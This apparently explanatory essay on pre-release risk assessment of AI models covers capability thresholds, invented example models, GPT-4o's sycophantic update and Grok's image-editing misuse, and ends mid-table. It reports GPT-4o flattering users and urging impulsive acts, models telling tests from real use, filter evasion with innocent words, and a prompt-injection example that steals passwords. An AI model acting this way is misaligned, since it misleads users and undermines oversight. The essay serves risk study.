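# Pre-release risk assessment of AI models and the later uses it does not cover

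## What a pre-release risk assessment covers

An AI developer does a pre-release risk assessment to find out what harm a model could cause, and to judge whether the risk is acceptable, before making the model available to outsiders. The developer tests the model, considers how people will use and misuse it, adds protections and records its reasons. The assessment feeds into the *release review*, the whole process in which the developer assesses a model's risks and decides whether and how to release it. Most of this is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union, South Korea and California among the few jurisdictions that have begun to make parts of it a legal duty.

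### The model and the product around it

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer never listed. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry. It has this range because developers train it on an enormous collection of text, images or audio instead of programming it for particular tasks. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, to reduce errors in its output. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer and by teaching it to refuse some requests. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data. It can give the model new abilities, such as reading radiological images, but can also remove its refusals.

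People usually use a model through a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Such a product typically has standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, tools such as a search engine, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Another company can build a customer-service chatbot on the same model, with its own instructions and tools. That company is a *downstream developer*, someone who modifies another developer's model or builds a product on it.

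A model that cannot find a software flaw unaided may find it once someone gives it a search engine and a place to run code. Anyone reading a test result therefore has to know whether the developer tested the bare model or the finished product, and which tools the model had.

### Five steps and an invented case

Older industries already have a procedure for judgments of this kind. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adapt it to the most capable AI systems from the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and set out five steps:

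1. *Planning.* The developer settles what the assessment covers, who will use the model and for what, and how much risk it will accept.
2. *Identification.* It looks for sources of harm, the events they could lead to and the consequences, and notes which protections already exist.
3. *Analysis.* It gathers evidence from its own tests and from outsiders, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
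4. *Evaluation.* It compares those estimates with the limits it set in planning.
5. *Mitigation.* Where a risk exceeds the limit, it reduces the risk, then analyses and evaluates again.

Suppose a company has trained a model, Larch, and wants to sell it as a writing assistant for office workers. In planning, the company decides to accept at most $100,000 a year in fraud losses that would not have happened without Larch. In identification, it recognizes that criminals could use Larch to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. In analysis, it estimates that this would lead to 400 extra successful frauds a year at $1,000 each, or $400,000. In evaluation, it finds that this estimate is four times the limit. In mitigation, it adds a filter that stops four in five of these frauds, leaving 80 frauds and $80,000 in losses a year. The company then repeats the evaluation,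 finds that the losses are under the limit, and releases Larch.

The sum uses safety engineers' definition of *risk*, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Multiplying the two is convenient, but it can give very different risks the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single $400 million loss also comes to $400,000 a year, yet few people would treat it as the same risk as 400 small frauds. For this reason, regulators in other industries, at least where deaths are at stake, more often limit the likelihood of harm at each of several levels of severity than set a single limit on the average harm.

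Risk also differs from hazard. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a guide to how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation makes decisions, defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the chance of that harm arising. Larch's skill at writing a convincing letter is a hazard. The risk that it leads to fraud depends on who gets hold of Larch and how wary their victims are.

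### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The planning step starts from *intended use*, meaning what the developer built the model for, who it expects to use it, and in what setting. Larch is intended for office workers writing letters and reports. *Foreseeable misuse* is harmful use that the developer does not intend but could reasonably expect, such as the phishing emails. Some uses are neither intended use nor foreseeable misuse. For example, an office worker who asks Larch about the dose of a medicine means no harm, but the company never built or tested Larch to give medical advice. Ziosi and colleagues want the scope to include unintended uses like this too.

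In practice, assessments often cover less than that. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and the methods for doing so remain immature. The problem is partly technical, because what a general-purpose model can do depends on how a person words the request and which tools the model is connected to. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless class it as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that experts agree on what developers should do but developers have not done it.

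### Why developers set limits on ability

In the Larch case, the 400 would be the hardest number to obtain. The company would need to know how many criminals would use Larch, how often they would succeed, and how many of those frauds they would have managed without it. Industries with long accident records can answer comparable questions, and their regulators set limits accordingly. Ziosi and colleagues quote two such limits from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable"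 below one in a million. Between the two figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

AI developers mostly set limits in the form of *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards or block release once a model reaches them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these thresholds as the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues observe that these documents typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. A typical threshold concerns whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in developing a biological weapon. Several companies released models in 2025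 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule this out, a decision that did not require them to estimate the probability of an attack.

Koessler and colleagues explain the preference for testing a model's abilities mainly by the weakness of risk estimates. AI has caused few recorded disasters, so risk estimates have to rely on modelling and expert opinion, which are least reliable for rare and very severe events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers. A developer can test an ability itself before release and get a much less uncertain answer than a risk estimate would give.

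The nuclear limits apply to accidents. ONR considers security threats from an intelligent adversary who plans "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many safety concerns are, and it judges them qualitatively. Much of what worries AI developers is deliberate misuse, and it would be unfair to fault them for lacking a one-in-a-billion figure there. They have less excuse for harms that arise when a model malfunctions.

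Capability is only a proxy for risk. It does not account for how many people might misuse a model, how skilled and willing they are, or how prepared society is to cope. A capability threshold may therefore be too strict, because it leaves out obstacles that would stop most attackers, or too lax, allowing a release whose risk nobody would accept if they could see it. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when a developer has not linked them to a specific way the model could lead to harm. They also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

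Koessler and colleagues propose using both kinds of limit. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on the capability threshold. For Larch, the company would start from $100,000, work back to 100 successful frauds a year, and ask how persuasive the model's letters must be before criminals reach that number. Because the calculation still relies on uncertain estimates, Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform decisions without dictating them. But the company would at least have decided how much risk is acceptable before it had a finished product to sell. Some developers instead judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline.

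### Safeguards, residual risk and the written record

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes harm less likely. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as trained refusals, and others are added around it, such as filters, monitoring, and bans on abusive users' accounts. Safety engineers rank such measures by how well they last. They prefer inherently safe designs, then guards and protective devices, and finally instructions to the user, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. This ranking applies only partly to AI. The nearest thing to a safe design is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this works for complex scientific knowledge but less well for simple tendencies such as abusive language.

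The risk before any safeguard is the *inherent risk*, which is $400,000 for Larch. The *residual risk* is what remains after safeguards are counted, here $80,000. The company compares the residual risk with its limit, so an error about the safeguard can lead to the wrong decision about release. If the filter stops 70 percent of the frauds rather than 80, the residual risk is $120,000 and Larch should not have been released. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a safety margin for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave none.

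Adding a second safeguard helps, but by less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Suppose the company also trains Larch to refuse, and the refusals alone would stop four in five of the frauds. If the filter and the refusals fail independently, only one fraud in 25 gets through, and the expected loss falls to $16,000. If the same wording defeats both, the loss stays at $80,000. A reviewer of a model with several safeguards should ask whether anyone tested them together, against a person trying to get past all of them.

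The developer usually publishes its findings in a *model card* or *system card*. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Today a card typically records the model's purpose, guidelines for its use, some information about the training data and method, scores on standard tests, the results of safety tests, and known limitations. A system card covers the product, including the filters and tools around the model. Outsiders can check either one to see which uses the developer had in mind and what it had tested when it wrote the card.

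### Hosted and open-weight release

The form of release determines what the developer can still do if the assessment is wrong. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's servers. Customers use it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests, and some providers also let customers fine-tune a model there. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

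If Larch is a hosted model and phishing rises, the company may notice it in the requests that reach its servers. It can then close the accounts responsible and tighten the filter for every user at once. As a last resort, it can switch Larch off. However, the company may miss some misuse because it looks like ordinary work.

Once the company publishes the weights, it loses most of this control. People run Larch on their own machines, where the company can't see their requests. The filter was separate software on the company's servers, so it is not included with the weights. The refusals remain, but fine-tuning can remove them. The company can publish a corrected version but can't be sure people will install it, and nobody can recall every copy of the old one. The company can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the old version down, which deters casual users, but Bengio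 and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

Developers may publish weights so that users can keep sensitive data on their own computers, outside researchers can examine the model closely, and people with little money can adapt it to languages and trades the developer would never have served. But the $80,000 estimate for phishing assumed a filter that downloaders will not have. Before publishing Larch's weights, the company would have to repeat the analysis without the filter or refusals, starting again from $400,000.

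## Why later uses fall outside the assessment

A test result describes how a model behaved under particular conditions. These include the model's version, settings and tools, the task, which users the tester's requests most resembled, and where the answers went, such as a private chat window. If any of these conditions changes, the result may still hold, but someone needs a reason to think so. The developer controls all of them before release. Afterwards, customers, downstream developers and the developer's own product teams change them every day.

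### Counting the combinations

Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented writing assistant, tries to list the ways people might use it and comes up with 50 types of task, 20 sets of tools, 10 languages and 5 groups of users. Any task can occur with any tools, in any language and for any group, so there are 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 combinations. A review that tests 2,000 of them covers 4 percent. If each test takes an expert half an hour, that review takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work, and testing all 50,000 would take the same person more than twelve years.

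Small changes to the product can add many combinations to the total. Connecting Larch to one more set of tools adds 2,500, more than the whole review tested. Selling a second version of the model alongside the first doubles the total to 100,000. The original 50,000 also includes only what the company thought of, so a 51st type of task that nobody listed is not counted even among the untested 96 percent.

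How much this matters depends on how much Larch's behavior varies between combinations. If it hardly varied, 4 percent would be enough.

### The evaluation gap

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this problem, which recurs across the research, the *evaluation gap*. One cause is that many tests rely on a *benchmark*, a standard set of problems that may also appear in the model's training data. When they do, a high score partly reflects memory, and most developers neither track nor disclose the overlap.

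Testers also tend to use automated tests in tidy conditions. Researchers have found that a model's accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when they add irrelevant information to the question. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, wrote working code. People still had to put significant effort into the code's documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. A model's accuracy when it works alone also doesn't reliably predict how well a person and the model will do together. One study found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them more productive.

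Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so these results may not describe the best current systems. The studies also measure usefulness more than danger. They show that test results can change with the conditions, and mostly they found tests that made models look better than they were.

For a safety reviewer, underestimating a model's capabilities is a more serious error than overestimating them. Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends so heavily on the tester's choice of examples and wording that it is difficult to prove a model cannot do something dangerous. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. Test settings also affect scores. In 2025 results that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, Muennighoff and colleagues gave one model varying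 amounts of computing time to answer, and it scored much higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more time. A tester who allowed it little time would have underestimated it. Some models can now also distinguish a test from real use.

### What changes after release

Users bring tasks that the developer did not plan for. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work. ChatGPT already answered questions about health and relationships, so people needed no new feature to begin trusting it with more.

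Developers build new software around models. AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose computer programs, runs and scores the programs automatically, and feeds the best ones back for improvement. Bengio and colleagues count it among the systems that have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. They add that such advances often depend less on the raw power of the latest models than on how well people integrate them into a larger system. Asking the underlying models for a better algorithm in a chat window would have given little warning of what the full system could do.

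Others can change the model itself by fine-tuning it. Suppose a debt-collection agency fine-tunes Larch on 5,000 of its old letters, chosen because the recipients paid. The agency gets the persuasive style it wanted, but some of those letters threatened court action that it had no right to take, and its version of Larch now makes such threats too. Neither the agency nor the company that made Larch intended harm, but the company tested only the original weights, and the agency may test only whether people pay.

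After release, a model may gain users whose languages and assumptions its developer did not test for. Bengio and colleagues report an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages that use non-Latin scripts or have few digital resources. In another study, models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. A developer that tested only the American questions would have greatly overestimated how well the models could answer the Ethiopian ones. Benchmarks heavily favour English, so developers are least likely to test models in the languages and cultures where they perform worst.

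A failure that is rare in any one conversation can happen often once many people use a model, even when nothing else changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would appear about 500 times a week. A team that tried 10,000 conversations before release would probably not see it.

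Some harms take weeks to develop. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social contact. The evidence is early, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out such apps. A tester who reads replies one at a time cannot tell whether the apps cause these changes, because each reply may be kind and sensible. The tester would have to follow the same people for long enough to see whether their loneliness and social contact change.

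### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem with the model, which had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

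The fault came from further training. At this stage a model writes answers, OpenAI scores them by several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If a developer can be surprised by the combined effect of its own training changes, the debt-collection agency is unlikely to be better at predicting such effects.

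OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Its usual process includes automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experienced staff also spend time talking with each new model. The safety tests mostly cover harm by malicious users, though some cover sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users try the new model in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

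No test before launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not part of the launch process. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as wrong.

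The A/B test is the most instructive failure, because real people were using the model for their own purposes. OpenAI judged such tests by users' ratings, their preferences between two answers and how much they used the model. A flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also just trained the update partly on ratings, so the test was likely to reward the flattery it should have exposed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This omission became more serious as more people sought personal advice, because encouraging someone in distress to act on impulse can do much more harm than flattering them about a cover letter.

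OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is "small". It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even if the evidence consisted of testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

### Image editing with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and under common ownership with the social network X. People can use it inside X, on a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a discussion on X. Images made in the app or with the chatbot inside X stay private unless the user shares them. When someone tags @Grok in a public discussion, it posts the image in that discussion.

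The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the reviews behind Grok's image tools. It presents the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. In December 2024 xAI gave Grok an in-house image model, Aurora. In March 2025 it let the @Grok account create images, and about a month later edit them. In July it replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a real person's face. On December 23 and 24, 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures in X, including pictures other users had posted.

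Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. Some got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports put the total at 1.8 million, and the commissioner took no position on the exact number. xAI could not reliably break down such images on its own app, which weakens the usual assumption that a company hosting a model can see how people misuse it.

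X Corp., which runs X, had carried out a privacy impact assessment (a study of how a product could harm people's privacy) only for Aurora. It did not extend the assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok needed no separate assessment because the account processed no new data and only offered another way to reach existing services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed because an image that appears in a public discussion affects the person in it differently from one that stays in a private chat.

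xAI had even named the misuse. In its assessment it recognized that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. To reduce the risk, it relied on existing safeguards and limited how many requests people could make without logging in. Anyone who wanted to make many images would need an account, which xAI could then ban. This is a reasonable defense against a few determined offenders, but does much less against a crowd in which each person makes a handful of images. According to the commissioner, xAI did not consider that large numbers of users might do this, and it rated the periodic creation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

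The commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by failing to obtain valid consent from the people in the images and by launching the feature without properly assessing its risks or building robust safeguards. The companies disagreed, saying that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The companies began investigating on December 28 but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. X Corp. later reported that violations had fallen by about half, without making clear from what total. Both companies agreed to outside audits but declined to suspend Grok Imagine. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) said in a news release that current law gives the office no power to issue orders.

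The European Commission is also investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the European Union, as announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains that this includes whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it, but the Commission had not ruled on this by early December 2026.

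British regulators face a similar problem because the same model can fall inside or outside their reach depending on where people use it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case that covered X's duty to update its risk assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*. Digital Policy Alert records that in October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images because the law does not cover images made in that way.

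### Unforeseen uses and untested ones

An assessment can miss a use because nobody thought of it, or because somebody thought of it but nobody tested it. In the second case, the developer can add a test before release. If nobody imagined the use, the developer can only release the model cautiously, monitor how people use it and keep the ability to withdraw it.

OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy but did not test for it. It was less prepared for how many people would come to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice, though its safety tests already included questions about suicide and health. xAI foresaw the misuse of Grok but failed to assess the public channel through which much of the harm came, and it badly underestimated how many people would join in. Ziosi and colleagues point to published catalogues of harms involving chatbots, mental health and deepfakes, so both companies could have started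 from existing work.

In two lawsuits over Grok, state authorities dispute that its weak protection was an oversight. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users, and that their published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent". The AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have no place on Grok or X and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. No court has decided the claims. If Virginia is right, more tests would have changed little, because the companies already knew what their product would do.

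Two cases cannot show how often unforeseen uses cause harm. Both involved harms that the public recognized at once, which is partly why regulators and journalists examined them closely. They might never investigate a slower or less familiar harm. Still, companies that say a review failed because a use was unforeseen should have to show that it was, and on the published evidence neither OpenAI nor xAI could fully do so.

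### When earlier results carry over

Counting combinations can exaggerate the problem. Summarizing a lease takes much the same ability as summarizing a contract, so a developer that has tested one has learned a good deal about the other. Suppose Larch's 50 types of task draw on only 10 underlying abilities, and its 20 sets of tools fall into 4 kinds. The total drops to 10 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 combinations, and the review that seemed to cover 4 percent of the list covers all of it.

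The objection is sound for ordinary work in which the same ability produces the same result. It also applies to dangerous abilities if testers make the conditions as favorable to the model as they can. If a model fails at a hazardous task with good tools, ample computing time and an expert writing the requests, it will probably also fail for an amateur with fewer advantages. One demanding test can then replace thousands of easier ones, at least until someone builds better tools or fine-tunes the model.

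Careful selection helps even without such grouping. Trying each of Larch's 50 tasks with each of its 20 sets of tools takes at least 1,000 tests. By varying the language and user group systematically, the company can cover every other pair in the same 1,000 tests, such as each language with each user group. This catches any problem that two conditions are enough to cause. Covering every combination of task, tools and language would take at least 10,000 tests, five times as many as the review can run. Grok's harm depended on at least three conditions together: a tool that could edit real people's photographs, a public place to post the results and a large number of users willing to abuse it.

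Grouping fails when it joins things that only look alike. Scores for answering everyday questions differ between the United States and Ethiopia, so treating this as one ability is misleading. Grouping fails more completely when the harm does not come from a lack of ability. GPT-4o could still do mathematics and write code after the April update, but OpenAI's tests of those skills did not help predict whether it would encourage a reckless decision. Grok Imagine could already edit faces in July 2025, but a button added in December put the tool in front of far more people, a change that no test of image quality would have measured.

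Each time a developer treats two uses as one, it is therefore predicting that a result from the first will hold for the second. A reviewer can ask why the developer expects this, and the developer can often check with little effort. Before the company assumes that Larch is as reliable in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used working language, as in English, it could ask fluent speakers to read a few dozen of its Amharic letters. If the letters are poor, Amharic needs its own tests. Good letters would give the company some evidence that Larch writes well in Amharic, but none yet about what people in Ethiopia will use it for.

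## Setting the scope of a release review

A developer that cannot test every use has to choose the *scope* of its release review, meaning what the review will cover. It should write the scope down before testing begins, because a team that sets the scope afterwards may limit it to the tests that went well.

A developer can begin a release review in three common ways. It can list the uses it expects and ask what could go wrong in each. It can pick a few dangerous abilities and test whether the model has them. Or it can imagine particular attackers and work out how much the model would help them.

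### Starting from expected uses

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a model's use determines which of its risks matter. A model that occasionally invents a detail does little harm when it summarizes a film review for one reader, but could do a lot of harm when it summarizes a contract. A general score for how often the model invents things does not show this difference.

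Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM designed questionnaires to connect uses with risks and tried the idea on five risks, including invented facts, toxic language and *prompt injection*. In prompt injection, someone words an input so that the model disregards its instructions. A panel of five researchers named 14 conditions under which one of the five risks might arise, and the team turned each condition into questions. Someone who knows the intended use answers some of the questions at the start. Data scientists answer the rest when the company chooses a model and when it builds the product.

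One example is an assistant in a tourist attraction's visitor center. Visitors will type their own questions and see the answers, and some visitors may be malicious, so the project team marks prompt injection as a possible risk. If the model's documentation mentions no check for toxic language, Piorkowski and colleagues would mark toxic language as a possible risk too, because nobody has shown that the model avoids it. Reviewers then decide which of the marked risks are relevant.

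This approach finds harms that come from ordinary use. One question covers people whom the output may affect even if they never use the model. But the method suits a company with a single product better than the developer of a general-purpose model, which would have to fill in the forms for hundreds of uses. It leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, and its designers have not tested whether people who use it find more risks than people who don't. A list of expected uses also misses unexpected ones and can't show which minor uses will grow, as personal advice did on ChatGPT.

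### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Most frontier safety frameworks begin with what the model can do. The developer picks a few *risk domains*, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold in each. The developer does not need to list the model's uses, because a model that fails at a hazardous task under the most favorable conditions will probably fail in any product built on it. For severe harms that depend on a rare ability, starting with capabilities takes the least work.

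It works poorly for harms such as GPT-4o's flattery, which need no rare ability, and it ignores how many people will use the model.

Testers still have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in April 2026. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without specifying the resources. A tester who knows only that the attacker has "medium" resources cannot tell whether to spend a day or a month trying to get the model to help with an attack. Magic, an AI developer, is far more exact, describing a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all.

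### Starting from a threat scenario

A *threat scenario* describes an attacker, the attacker's means and a target. Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, provides terms for describing the attacker and some of the means. It rates attackers on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organization, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to more than six months. Zhang based the money tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars.

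Zhang describes two attackers. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with very little money and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the science, so testing whether the model can recite it would reveal little. Zhang suggests having trained biologists play the attacker to test whether the model helps with planning. The other is a group of five criminals who have money and technical skill but know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. For this group, the tester should find out whether the model speeds up research on the target and lets less expert people carry out the attack. The two attackers need different tests, even though both could be called "moderately capable".

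The tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang, who designed the scale, places the graduate researcher in a tier for people who run AI models on their own equipment, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services. If Zhang's own example doesn't fit the scale, two companies may well rate the same attacker differently. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a reviewer has to choose a few and justify the choice.

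Zhang's scheme has no attribute for the target, so a reviewer must add one. A group that can break into a small clinic running old software may be unable to break into a bank. One scenario in Meta's framework is a useful model because it specifies the target, a company network with every security update installed and a second login check in place. The AI system must break into this network from start to finish without human help.

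Scenarios are good at showing which obstacle a model would remove for an attacker. They do not help with harm that nobody intends. Zhang's version covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also rates one person or organization at a time, so it would miss a large group of unskilled users like those who misused Grok.

A developer can use all three approaches without tripling the work. It can test most deeply for dangerous capabilities and use scenarios to set the conditions for those tests, including the tools, the time and the skill of the people involved. It can then spend the remaining effort on harms from expected uses that require neither a rare ability nor an attacker.

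### Making the choices in order

Suppose a company is about to release Alder, a coding model that runs on the company's servers. Alder can edit the files in a customer's software project, run the code and browse the web. The company can set the scope of its review by making seven choices, each of which narrows the next. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) contains much of the relevant advice. This guide from the University of California, Berkeley, now in version 1.1, adapts voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to general-purpose models.

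The company first defines the *system boundary*, meaning what the review covers. It plans to sell Alder both as a finished coding assistant and through an API on which other companies can build. The assistant asks the user for permission before Alder deletes anything, but API customers can leave that step out. A review of the assistant alone would therefore make the API look safer than it is. Barrett and colleagues also propose that developers divide the work with customers by giving responsibility for each risk to whoever has substantially better information or ability to assess it. Alder's developer knows its training data and can look for weaknesses that come from it, while a hospital that builds on Alder knows how its staff will use the result.

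It then lists the tools and access that Alder could foreseeably have. Barrett and colleagues want developers to plan for tools that others may add as well as those the developers supply. A practical test is whether customers already connect a tool to competing models. They do this with email and cloud accounts, so Alder's review should include both, though the company provides neither.

Web access needs particular care because strangers can reach the model through the pages it reads. Alder may open a page of programming advice that hides an instruction to copy the customer's passwords to another site. Browsing also lets Alder look up software flaws discovered after its training ended, which can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Barrett and colleagues noted in January 2025 that models routinely had web access, but still recommended limiting it for agents with hazardous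 capabilities. Berkeley has since published a separate profile for agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports Berkeley's argument that model-centered approaches cannot adequately deal with systems that act on their own.

The list of user groups should include people the company did not design Alder for. Professional programmers can check the code Alder writes, but a shop owner who has never programmed will probably run whatever it produces. The company should also estimate how many people will use Alder, since even a rare fault, such as deleting the wrong files, will recur with enough users.

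To list misuses, the company can start with public databases of AI incidents and with what people have already done with similar models. Barrett and colleagues include identifying foreseeable misuse among their minimum expectations. "Cybercrime" is too vague an entry to test. A better entry is "five criminals with a week and $100,000 use Alder to break into a regional hospital that is behind on its security updates." The list should also include at least one misuse that involves many people, such as thousands of users each asking Alder to copy personal details from a few social media profiles.

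Alder will affect some people who never open it, including the hospital's patients, the owners of websites that Alder visits, and anyone whose personal data sits in software that Alder wrote badly. Barrett and colleagues suggest working through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asking how the system could affect each right. For the article on privacy, they ask how someone could use the system for surveillance. X and xAI might have given the @Grok account more attention if they had started by considering the person in the photograph.

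The company next decides how deeply to test each item. Barrett and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 advice that specialists should spend more than 100 hours probing a model in each domain. They also quote a warning that shallow testing can give false assurance. A company with 1,000 hours can examine at most nine domains at that depth, so it has to rank them. Barrett and colleagues want the ranking to reflect how severe and irreversible a harm would be, as well as how likely. They also tell developers not to drop a risk because it is hard to measure. Even without a reliable score, experts can probe the model by hand and describe what they find.

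The depth of a test depends on the computing budget as well as the hours spent. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget. A test that imitates a well-funded attacker therefore needs a comparable budget.

Finally, the company lists what it did not assess and why. Barrett and colleagues take this step from the national guidance, under which developers should record the risks they will not measure and justify leaving them out. Without such a list, readers may assume that the company looked for an unmentioned risk and found nothing. Customers also learn from the list what they must check themselves, and the company has a record of risks to revisit.

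### A scope sheet for Alder

The company can fit its choices on one page:

| Choice | Entry for Alder |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Alder 1.0 as a coding assistant, with its filters and permission screen; the same model through the API, without the permission screen |
| Tools and access | Web browsing, file editing and running code; email and cloud accounts that customers connect themselves |
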